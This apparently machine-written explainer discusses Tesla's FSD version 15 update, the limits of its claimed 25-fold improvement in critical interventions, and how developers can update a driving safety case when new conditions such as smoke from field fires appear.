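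Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 in late 2026. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a Turkish newspaper report, says this single update changes every part of the driving network and adjusts how the car controls its speed in bad weather. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* reports Tesla's claim that a new visual encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features, improves a measure of critical interventions 25-fold. Tesla did not publish the figures behind the claim, and even a correct average would not show what happened in fog. A count of interventions also depends on drivers noticing that something is wrong, so it may miss a lorry that neither the car nor the driver saw. The update also makes the attention check less strict in the faster driving profiles, which could reduce the number of interventions without making the car safer.

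Developers can limit the risk of an update by first running the new monitor in the background, where it records alarms but does not control the car. They can then release it to a small share of the fleet and compare those cars with others on the same roads in the same weather. Before the release, they should write down the improvement they expect. NHTSA asks Tesla for the expected and actual reduction in crash rate from each relevant change. A company that never recorded a prediction cannot show that an update worked as intended.

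### Adding new conditions to the safety case

Experience on the road will also reveal conditions that the safety case omits. Suppose the car's log shows five late alarms in smoke from burning fields, but the safety case mentions only fog. Smoke particles are usually smaller than fog droplets and scatter light differently, so the visibility instrument may give the wrong reading. The developers first need to protect cars already on the road, perhaps by warning drivers in affected areas and lowering the car's top speed there. They then find each claim in the safety argument that assumes the air contains water droplets.

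The evidence for the radar may need little change, because smoke hardly affects radio waves. The monitor needs new tests in smoke of measured density, and so does the detector if the car will keep driving itself in smoke. Until those tests are complete, the operating domain should exclude smoke, and the car must be able to recognise it. If the instrument cannot do this reliably, the developers could use fire reports or ask the driver.

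They should also add smoke to their record of rare situations. One new condition in a million scenes would hardly change the estimated missing mass, but if new ones kept appearing, that would show the tail is heavier than they assumed. The limit on remaining risk might then no longer hold, even if the car correctly handles every condition already on the list.
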